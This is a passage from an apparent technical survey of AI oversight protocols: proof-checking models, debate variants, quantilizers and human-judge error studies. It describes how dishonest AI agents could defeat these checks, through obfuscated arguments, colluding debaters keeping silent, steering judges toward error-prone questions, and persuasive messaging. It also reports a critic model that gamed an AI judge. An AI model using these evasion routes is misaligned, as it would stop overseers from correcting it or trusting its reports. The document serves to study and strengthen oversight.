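A protocol is useful only if real models can play the honest prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer to a hand-written checker. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because

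$$3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42 = 6 .$$

The checker verifies that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero.

A model trained only to give answers was right 99.8 per cent of the time, but a user couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3 per cent of pairs. Further training, with the checker's verdict as the reward, raised this to 78.3 per cent. Another model, trained on examples that included intermediate steps, reached 96 per cent.

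The checker rejects every wrong answer, on any input and from any model, but the 96 per cent figure is an average over inputs like those in the test and could be much lower on others. An overseer that accepts only proved answers would therefore be safe on every input, but might often go without an answer on unfamiliar problems.

The experiment tests whether models can learn to prove their answers. It doesn't show that the proofs are useful, because finding a common divisor is easy without them. Each task also needed its own model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out another limit, that people must design the checker by hand, and explores checkers that learn instead. A hand-written checker still has an advantage for an overseer facing a hostile agent, because someone can prove it sound against every prover.

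Amit and colleagues count models that write formal, machine-checkable proofs as another case of the same idea. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry, which proves olympiad-level geometry problems, so the method already works well beyond arithmetic. Nobody has to trust such a model, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof regardless of what wrote it.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

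All these protocols need a precise claim. For example, "no combination of offers meets these conditions" can be turned into a polynomial, but "this supplier is honest" can't. The protocols of Chen and colleagues only partly relax this requirement. They let the computation consult a person, but the checker still needs a description of the computation, and Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the overseer can't describe the task at all. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note the same restriction, that the computation has to be fixed at the start. In their own protocol, the AIs can break a claim into parts as they go.

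The checker also has to carry out every step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the checker is an algorithm that does this, while a person reviewing a model's answer can make mistakes. In the protocols with an oracle, a program can do the arithmetic, but the guarantee still depends on the lawyer's judgments. If the lawyer wrongly calls most of the passages fair, the agent can convince the checker that most of them are fair.

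An agent can mislead the company without proving anything false, even if the checker is perfect. Suppose the agent also prepares the list of offers and leaves out one that would have made a cheap combination possible. Its proof that no combination works is then valid for that list, and the checker is right to accept it. The agent could also misstate one of Jones's conditions. The company has to draw up the list itself, or check it against the suppliers' letters, before the odds of 3 in $10^{17}$ have any bearing on what it should buy.

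## Does debate between AIs hold against a debater of any capability?

A checker that questions a single agent can't efficiently confirm that all 10,000 passages of a contract are fair, because it would have to find any unfair passage by itself. A second AI could read the whole contract and object to, say, passage 7,316, so that the checker has to read only that passage. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge who has much less time or ability than they do.

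Call the AI that defends a claim Alice and the AI that attacks it Bob. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define what a protocol has to achieve. Let $A$ and $B$ be the honest strategies for Alice and Bob, and let $c > \tfrac12 > s$. Then

$$\text{if the claim is true,}\quad \forall B' : \Pr[\text{judge accepts after } A \text{ debates } B'] \ge c ,$$

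$$\text{if the claim is false,}\quad \forall A' : \Pr[\text{judge accepts after } A' \text{ debates } B] \le s .$$

Each condition covers every dishonest opponent, including one with unlimited computing power, but assumes that the other debater follows the protocol. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the overseer can supply an honest debater. The protocols differ most in what that debater must be able to compute.

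### Two unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

For their main theorem, they replace the person with a fast program. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, and suppose Alice claims seven:

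1. Alice has to split her count. She says that there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob picks the range from 8 to 15.
2. She says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15.
3. She says that there is one prime in each half of that range. Bob picks 14 to 15.
4. She has to say that 14 or 15 is prime, and chooses 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

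Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below $2^{200}$ takes 200 rounds. The judge only adds numbers and tests one of them. But Bob has to know which half of each range contains the false count. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues mention takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for numbers of $n$ bits, which is about $2^{100}$ steps here. The theorem therefore holds against a liar with unlimited computing power only if the honest debater has unlimited computing power too.

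Shamir's theorem shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast program of the same claims. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem can fail for computations that consult a human judge. Competition between two provers still allows efficient checking of these computations.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an honest debater and a liar used the same search method. The judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time without debate and 88.9 per cent of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. The liar still won about one game in nine, even though it had to commit to a false digit in advance.

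### A flaw that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Barnes identified this weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Let $x$ be the product of two large secret primes. To argue that $x$ is prime, Alice splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

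Bob knows this is false, because a fast test shows that $x$ isn't prime without revealing its factors. But to pick the interval with the flaw, he would have to factor $x$. If $x$ has 2,048 bits, its smaller factor is below $2^{1024}$. Bob would need to choose the correct half about 1,024 times in a row, and his chance of doing so by guessing is about $2^{-1024}$.

Alice doesn't need to be more capable than Bob to make her argument, which takes little computation to produce. Like Bob, she doesn't know where the flaw is. The difficulty of factoring helps an overseer who relies on digital signatures, but in this debate it helps Alice, who is lying.

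In this example, Bob could present the fast test and a proof that it works. But he is in trouble when he has good reason to doubt a claim and no short argument against it. The judge can't just take his word that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Whether or not the argument is flawed, a judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but here an honest and a dishonest Bob would say much the same things.

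The problem isn't only theoretical, since it arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in the 2023 paper, avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. Bob then points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For the contract, Alice would have to give a verdict on each of the 10,000 passages and show how she combined those verdicts.

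If the argument has $T$ steps and each question to a person has length $\ell$, the costs are

$$\text{honest debater: } O(T\log T), \qquad \text{judge: } O(\ell\log T),$$

and the number of questions to a person doesn't grow with $T$. The liar may have unlimited computing power. An honest Bob can still find the error by going through the steps one by one, because each step is simple and he knows how a person would judge it. The theory gives both debaters access to the same human-judgement oracle as the judge, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may credit AI systems with too accurate a knowledge of human judgement.

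People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the paper also has a protocol for answers that vary at random. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The protocol then uses a random number to decide the answer for that step, and both debaters help choose the number so that neither controls it. If Bob objects to one of Alice's probabilities, the judge asks people that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability she stated.

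The number of answers the judge needs depends on a constant $K$. If every answer's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result shifts by at most $K\delta$. With $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, the judge collects

$$192\,d^2 \ln 100$$

answers. For $K = 1$, this is about 20 million answers to a single question. The figure is the same for a contract of ten pages or ten million, but no company could collect that many. The machine-checked version of the theorem uses different constants, and a practical design would presumably look for much smaller ones. As it stands, "a constant amount of human judgement" describes how the cost grows and says little about whether anyone can afford it.

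A more basic limitation is that the theorem covers only claims a person could verify by reading the full argument, given enough time. If a claim depends on ten levels of evidence with 99 items at each branch, the full argument has about $9 \times 10^{19}$ items at the bottom, too many for Alice or Bob to get through.

### An estimator that keeps pace with the liar

Prover-estimator debate goes back to examining only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into $q$ sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off his estimate is, provided she gets the direction right. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a person settles the last sub-claim.

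Suppose exactly one of the $q$ sub-claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says each has a $1/q$ chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only $1/q$. After another such round, the error is at most about $1/q^2$. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate.

An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. A step is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The protocol may reject a true claim if the only available argument is unstable. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to win against a false claim.

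The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by conditional probabilities, how likely each sub-claim is given the others. The July 2026 version instead uses the separate probability of each sub-claim, and it adds three authors who found and fixed the error.

In the corrected theorem, Bob's strategy is a circuit that may consult Alice's strategy at every gate. For questions of $n$ bits, $d$ levels and an error of $\eta$ in the rewards, its size is

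$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right) .$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as effort comparable to the liar's, because they measure Bob's effort relative to Alice's strategy. But the size grows with the number of levels and the number of sub-claims per step, and $\eta$ has to shrink as levels are added. They claim only a polynomial improvement over checking the full argument, and only when the argument is very stable. Even a small debate can take a lot of effort. Suppose each step is decided by a majority of five sub-claims, four of which are true, which makes it 2-stable. With three levels, guaranteeing that Alice answers at least 95 per cent of questions correctly requires $\eta = 1/1600$. The expression then comes to about four trillion times $n$, before any constant factor. With 99 sub-claims per step, the debate would be infeasible, since $2^{3q}$ would be $2^{297}$.

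The order of the quantifiers is also less favourable than in the other protocols. For every Alice there is a Bob who holds her rewards down, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. This may be acceptable during training, because developers can keep retraining Bob against the current Alice, and the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. But it isn't a guarantee against an agent of any capability, because an Alice who improves after training could become too capable for the Bob she was trained against.

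The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and the paper relies on training to find him or something as good. The guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice might still win with a lie on the few questions that matter most to her.

### A protocol that never asks Bob where the flaw is

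Li and colleagues remove most of these weaknesses by changing Bob's role. He checks whether Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims, then chooses a sub-claim at random.

Suppose Alice claims that a supplier is reliable. The company has agreed that a supplier is reliable if most of its last 99 orders went well. An order went well if most of 99 sampled items arrived in good condition, and an item is in good condition if it passes most of 99 checks. A person can settle each check by looking at one photograph, so there are $99^3 = 970{,}299$ photographs.

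If Alice says that 50 of the 99 orders went well, a single false answer could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to examine all 50 to be sure of finding it. If she says 66, the conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. Fractional block sensitivity makes this difference precise for any rule that combines answers. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the result. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

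$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive set } S .$$

With 66 orders reported as good, each sensitive set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of $1/17$ on each order is enough, and the sensitivity is $66/17 \approx 3.9$. With 50 orders reported as good, the sensitivity is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is $\rho$-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the correct answers is at most $\rho$, so both protocols suit the same arguments.

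Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule, the number of levels $d$ and a limit $\rho$. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. Alice states her answer to the main question, which becomes the current claim.
2. She splits the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if the split is invalid, or if the rule applied to her answers doesn't give the answer she is defending.
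3. Bob computes the sensitivity. If it is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$, and it becomes the current claim.
5. After $d$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, a person answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

### Why a lie survives so rarely

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and she passes both checks. Let $F$ be the set of sub-claims that she has answered falsely. Correcting all of them would give the true answer to the current claim, which is the opposite of hers. $F$ is therefore a sensitive set, and its total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all sub-claims is at most $\rho$, so

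$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a false answer}] = \frac{\sum_{i\in F} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \ge \frac1\rho .$$

If Bob does pick a false answer, Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same argument applies at the next level. With probability at least $1/\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, her lie leads to a question that a person can answer, and she loses:

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses after a false claim}] \ge \rho^{-d} .$$

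This argument places no limit on Alice's computing power. She can use as much of it as she likes to choose where to put her lies, but she has to choose before Bob makes his random draw.

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/64$ per run. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so the overseer can reject the claim the first time she loses. The chance that a false claim survives $N$ runs is at most $(63/64)^N$, which falls below 1 per cent at $N = 293$, so a person looks at 293 photographs instead of 970,299. The bound holds even if Alice remembers earlier runs, because Bob makes new draws each time.

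A stricter limit makes lies easier to catch but requires stronger evidence from an honest Alice. For majority votes among 99 sub-claims, with three levels, the trade-off is:

| Limit $\rho$ | Fewest sub-claims Alice can report as true | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | at least 1 in 8 | 35 |
| 3 | 74 | at least 1 in 27 | 123 |
| 4 | 66 | at least 1 in 64 | 293 |
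| 10 | 55 | at least 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

An honest Alice needs this margin at every level the debate reaches. An order with 52 good items out of 99 counts as good, but if she reports it as good and Bob picks it, she loses under a limit of 4. She also has to know the answers to the sub-claims at each level, which comes to 297 answers per run, most of them about whole orders or items. The theorem assumes that she can work them out.

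The prover-estimator protocol, like the robust single-prover protocols, saves no work when the claim is that nothing is wrong. If all 99 clauses of a contract have to be fair, the sensitivity is 99. The same goes for a mathematical proof, where every step has to be right. For formal mathematics, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" suggests machine-checked proofs instead.

### No protocol can do much better

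Li and colleagues also prove that the overhead of $\rho^d$ is close to the best possible. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that may question Alice freely but may ask the human-judgement oracle at most $m$ questions. The questions at the bottom of the argument must all be different.

The supplier example shows why the bound holds. Suppose that at every level, exactly 66 of the 99 sub-claims under each true claim are true. The checker divides its $m$ questions among the photographs. Some group of 17 good orders gets at most $17/66$ of the questions, because that is the average over all such groups. Within each of those orders, some 17 good items get at most $17/66$ of that order's questions, and the same is true of the photographs for each item.

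Now change the answers for these $17^3 = 4{,}913$ photographs. The supplier is no longer reliable, but the checker looks at one of the changed photographs with probability at most

$$m\left(\frac{17}{66}\right)^3 \approx \frac{m}{58.5} .$$

If it looks at none of them, it sees exactly what it would have seen before the change, since Alice can keep giving the same answers. In general, a checker that has to be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both situations needs

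$$m \ge (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions when every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. For 99 per cent confidence in the example, it needs at least 58 photographs. The protocol's 293 is about five times that, and both figures grow in proportion to $\rho^d$. With ten levels and a sensitivity of 4, even the best protocol would need about a million answers.

### Why can other protocols manage with a few questions?

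The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the number of human answers doesn't grow with the size of the argument, because the lower bound counts every use of human judgement by Bob as well as by the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob goes through the whole argument himself, predicting how a person would answer each question, and passes only one question to the judge.

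Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, take this division of labour to its limit. They assume two unlimited debaters and count how many bits a judge has to read. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit that computes the answer. Bob names one gate where her value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, this takes at most

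$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or 23 for a circuit of about a million gates.

In a debate about an input of $n$ bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ can provably settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge may also have a fixed set of notes for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

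According to the paper, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is the lower limit. The guaranteed number depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate, and would be 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. Most of these queries only read the number of the disputed gate, so they aren't each a separate human judgement. Human time is therefore a smaller obstacle than supplying an honest debater that can find the error.

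### Could a small program play Bob?

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only has to solve an optimisation problem and draw a random number, so he doesn't need to know anything about suppliers, orders or photographs. An ordinary program can do both tasks, so the company could write Bob itself and leave Alice as the only AI in the debate. Like the payment gate's guarantee, the debate's guarantee would then hold for one fixed protocol against every possible strategy of the agent.

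The computation needed to solve the optimisation problem depends on the rule for combining answers. The problem has one condition for each sensitive set, and $q$ sub-claims can have almost $2^q$ such sets. Ten sub-claims give up to about a thousand conditions, which a computer can handle easily. With 99 sub-claims, of which 66 are reported as true, there are about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose 17 of the 66, which is too many conditions for a program to list in practice.

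In a majority vote over 99 sub-claims, if Alice reports $k \ge 50$ of them as true, the best weight for each of those $k$ is $1/(k-49)$, and the sensitivity is $k/(k-49)$. Bob then only has to count her answers, compare one fraction with $\rho$ and pick one of the $k$ at random. The proof also works with suboptimal weights, as long as the weights in every sensitive set sum to at least 1 and all the weights sum to at most $\rho$. The company could therefore allow a short list of rules and prove in advance that the weights it chose for each rule meet these conditions.

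Splitting each claim into fewer parts also limits the compute the program needs, but it adds levels. Six levels of ten sub-claims cover a million questions, about as many as three levels of 99. With $\rho = 4$, the three extra levels reduce the chance of catching a lie from 1 in 64 per run to 1 in 4,096.

A program has no knowledge of human judgement, so people have to supply all the answers that the lower bound requires. A more knowledgeable Bob could reduce the number of answers people must supply, but the company would then have to trust an AI.

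The trusted base still contains more than the program. Alice must not be able to predict the random draws, as in sum-check, or alter the photographs. The company also needs a way to tell whether a split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the claim. This is easy when the sub-claims cover the last 99 orders in a ledger that Alice can't edit. If she may choose her own evidence, she could pick 99 good orders out of 500, and no small program can recognise every such selection in ordinary language, so a person would have to review up to three splits per run, or 879 in 293 runs.

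The method is therefore strongest for claims whose structure the company can set in advance. The protocol is far more flexible if Alice can divide the problem as she goes, but much of that flexibility depends on someone being able to judge her choices.

### If the debaters cooperate

None of the definitions covers a debate in which both AIs are dishonest. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the company to sign an unfair contract. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice calls every passage fair, Bob raises no objection, and the judge accepts her conclusion without asking the lawyer anything. If an AI plays Bob in the protocol of Li and colleagues, he can look for one of Alice's true answers each time and pick that. The person at the end then confirms her answer, so running the protocol 293 times is no better than running it once.

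Two AI debaters could cooperate by giving up some reward for an outcome that both prefer. The usual defence is that they are rivals because one wins only if the other loses, but that only describes how developers reward them in training. Developers may also train both roles from the same model, in which case the debaters probably share its aims. The risk is greatest after training. In the 2023 proposal, people no longer judge the debates at that stage, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so the only check is lost if Bob stays silent.

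If the company writes the program that plays Bob, there is no second AI for Alice to cooperate with. Where the attacker needs more knowledge than a program can have, the company could use several AI attackers. In doubly-efficient debate with consistent human answers, each attacker can name one step, and the judge can check every named step and reject the claim if any is wrong. A dishonest attacker can waste the judge's time but can't make a correct step fail. One honest and competent attacker is therefore enough, however many others cooperate with Alice, whereas a vote would need an honest majority. But ten attackers built from the same model may all stay silent about a wrong step, so here too the company has to count how many different models the attackers come from.

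Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even an honest attacker protects only the correctness of the verdict, because a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the transcript conveys.

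## What if the human judge can be misled?

Each run of the supplier debate ends with a person looking at one photograph, and the proof assumes that the person judges it correctly. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theory of debate also treats human judgement as an oracle that the protocol can only query. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the case a developer would need to make before relying on debate, lists "good human input" as one of its assumptions, meaning that people must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.

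People make mistakes, of course. How much those mistakes matter depends on whether a hostile agent can search for them.

### One error rate, two outcomes

In the supplier example, the record has 970,299 photographs. Alice reports 66 of the 99 sub-claims as true at every level, and the person misjudges 0.5 per cent of the photographs.

Suppose first that the mistakes fall at random. An honest Alice then loses about 0.5 per cent of runs, so the company can no longer reject her claim the first time she loses, because over 293 runs it would reject a true claim about three times in four. But a lying Alice loses at least 2 per cent of runs. The company can tell the two apart by running the debate 1,200 times and rejecting the claim if she loses 13 or more. The chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one are then each below 1 per cent. The main effect of random mistakes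 is therefore that the company must run about four times as many debates.

Now suppose the mistakes fall where Alice needs them. As in the proof of the lower bound, 4,913 well-placed photographs, also 0.5 per cent of the total, can decide whether a supplier counts as reliable. If an unreliable supplier falls short by exactly those photographs and the person misreads all of them, Alice wins every run.

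Even if Alice cannot alter the photographs, she may be able to choose which supplier to recommend. If the company has 10,000 suppliers, all 4,913 mistakes could concern one of them. The person's error rate over all the photographs would then be about one in two million, but an agent with unlimited computing power could still find that supplier.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the same gap in general terms. An upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the share of questions people get wrong could apply to the questions they normally receive, or to the questions that trained debaters end up sending them. A small $\varepsilon$ on ordinary questions doesn't make the protocol safe, because debaters could steer towards rare, strange questions that people mostly get wrong.

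### Counting the messages

An overseer can limit this search without knowing how capable the agent is. Suppose the agent asks the director to approve payments on a form with two boxes, one for the payee and one for the reason, each with 32 options. The agent can then send only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024 = 2^{10}$ different forms, so each form carries at most 10 bits of information.

Let $M_i$ be the event that form $i$ would mislead the director into approving a bad payment. The probability reflects whatever the company doesn't know about the director, such as mood, memory and blind spots. If each form misleads with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and there are at most $2^b$ forms, then

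$$\Pr[\text{some form misleads}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{2^b} \Pr[M_i] \le 2^b\,\varepsilon .$$

The bound holds even for an agent with a perfect model of the director, because it limits the chance that a misleading form exists. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the bound is about 0.1 per cent for 10 bits. It doubles with each further bit and passes 100 per cent at 20 bits, where it gives no protection. Two words chosen freely from a list of 1,024 amount to 20 bits.

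The count of possible messages must include everything the agent can vary and the director can notice. If the agent also chooses the minute of an eight-hour day at which the form arrives, there are 480 times as many messages, and the bound rises from about 0.1 to 49 per cent. The risk can also add up over time. If the director's blind spots change from one request to the next, then at 20 requests a day, even the original bound of about 0.1 per cent per request adds up to more than 100 per cent on the 49th day.

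The hardest premise to justify is that $\varepsilon$ applies to every form, including those that nobody has ever sent. An average would also suffice, but only if it gave all 1,024 forms equal weight. If staff have used only 1,000 of the forms, they have no evidence about the other 24, and one of those might mislead the director every time. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million would take about three million error-free trials per form, or about three billion in all, which is too many for any director to complete.

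### Quantilizers

If an overseer trusts the source of the messages, it can replace the limit on every message with a limit on their average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which applies this idea to actions in general. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $D$, such as the purchases the company's clerks would make. It ranks the possible actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If a clerk would choose evenly among 1,000 purchases, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses evenly among the top 100.

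The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Within the best fraction, the quantilizer keeps the proportions of $D$ and scales them up by $1/q$, and it never chooses anything else. Its probability $Q(a)$ of choosing action $a$ is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that $a$ causes, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,h(a) .$$

If the clerks' purchases cause £2 of unnoticed harm on average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most £20 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most £200.

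This derivation does not depend on how the ranking was made. The bound would still hold if a hostile agent with unlimited computing power supplied the ranking, provided that a trusted program does the sampling and the agent has no other way to act. It is not guaranteed if the agent only promises to quantilize.

The message bound has the same structure. Suppose a program draws 1,024 explanations from a trusted source and the agent picks one to show the director. The agent's choice can multiply the source's average risk, $\varepsilon$, by at most 1,024, the same factor as for 10 bits earlier. But $\varepsilon$ is now an average over explanations the company can collect and check.

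Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that this trade-off is the best possible. If a strategy makes an action $t$ times as likely as it is under $D$, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the strategy would then cause $t$ times as much harm as $D$. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be unlimited, because they may cancel out and make the average for $D$ look harmless. The £2 must therefore include only harms.

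Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games in which the score given to the program differed from the real goal. The quantilizers did better than programs trained purely to maximise the score, all of which exploited it. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizers outperformed the baselines, but in two of the games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them.

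A more serious objection is that quantilizing also multiplies rare, severe harms. The clerks' £2 might come from a one-in-a-million chance of losing £2 million. Over 73,000 purchases, that gives a 7 per cent chance of at least one such loss. If the disastrous purchase looks like a bargain, it will rank near the top, and a 0.1-quantilizer could make it ten times as likely, raising the chance over the same period to 52 per cent. A company should accept this risk only if it could survive the loss.

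Repeated decisions increase the risk, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a fraud requires five unusual steps in a row, and a clerk would take each with probability 1 per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately can raise each probability to 10 per cent, which makes the whole sequence 100,000 times as likely. To avoid this, the program would have to sample whole plans instead of single steps.

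### How persuasive are AI systems?

Free conversation gives an agent far more than 20 bits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved people another 4.6 points beyond that, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

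Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the other side had lied. The persuasion's effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that is too late to help a director who approves a payment within minutes.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that chatbots were more persuasive than a human advocate on immigration, shifting views by 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135. That comparison is less informative because the human appeared only in a video, which lasted at most a minute, and couldn't reply to viewers.

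Questions with right answers are a closer test of whether judges can be misled, because changing someone's mind about a policy isn't the same as misleading them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Accuracy stayed about the same when judges talked to a single AI assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Reading a debate between two AIs raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but the judges still got more than four questions in ten wrong. They had to judge whole questions, though, which were much harder than the single photograph at the end of the supplier debate.

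### How often do reviewers miss errors?

People who check an AI's answers can end up trusting the wrong ones more. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and could research it online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Extra guidance from GPT-4 brought no overall improvement.

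In an earlier test with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who could question it were right 69 per cent. They evidently changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When people also saw arguments for both options, they were right 73 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

Expert reviewers miss many errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of ordinary peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine major errors on average, and short training helped only modestly. These trials provide a baseline for human review, but they didn't test reviewers on AI work.

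AI work may be harder to review than human work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers train agents to satisfy reviewers, the remaining mistakes are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' errors may also differ from the human errors that reviewers have learned to spot.

Averages like these can refute an assumption of near-perfect judgement but can't establish it. If reviewers miss two-thirds of major errors, nobody should set $\varepsilon$ at one in a million for a long report. Suppose a better group of reviewers caught all of 3,000 planted errors. That would exclude an average miss rate above 0.1 per cent for errors of the kind planted, but an agent would be looking for an error of some other kind. The persuasion experiments have the same limit. They measured the average effect, over thousands of strangers, of what current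 models wrote when asked to persuade. An unbounded agent would need only one message that works on this director today, and no experiment has sampled from all the messages it could send.

### Narrower channels

The persuasion experiments support limiting how much an agent can send. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic had learned to exploit an AI judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the exploitation but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

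Neither result is a guarantee. Fifty words from a list of 1,024 can carry 500 bits, so the message bound gives no useful limit at that length. A bound that holds at any capability needs a channel about as narrow as the form with two boxes, and an honest agent then can't warn the director about anything the form omits. Consensus sampling, which limits hostile models to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response, could provide a channel this narrow for longer texts if enough of the models are safe.

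### Questions chosen after the agent commits

Random draws also limit the harm from the judge's mistakes, since Alice has to place her lies before Bob chooses. If the person misjudges at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the photographs Bob could draw, the mistakes can hide at most that share of his draws, so

$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses after a false claim}] \ge \rho^{-d} - \varepsilon .$$

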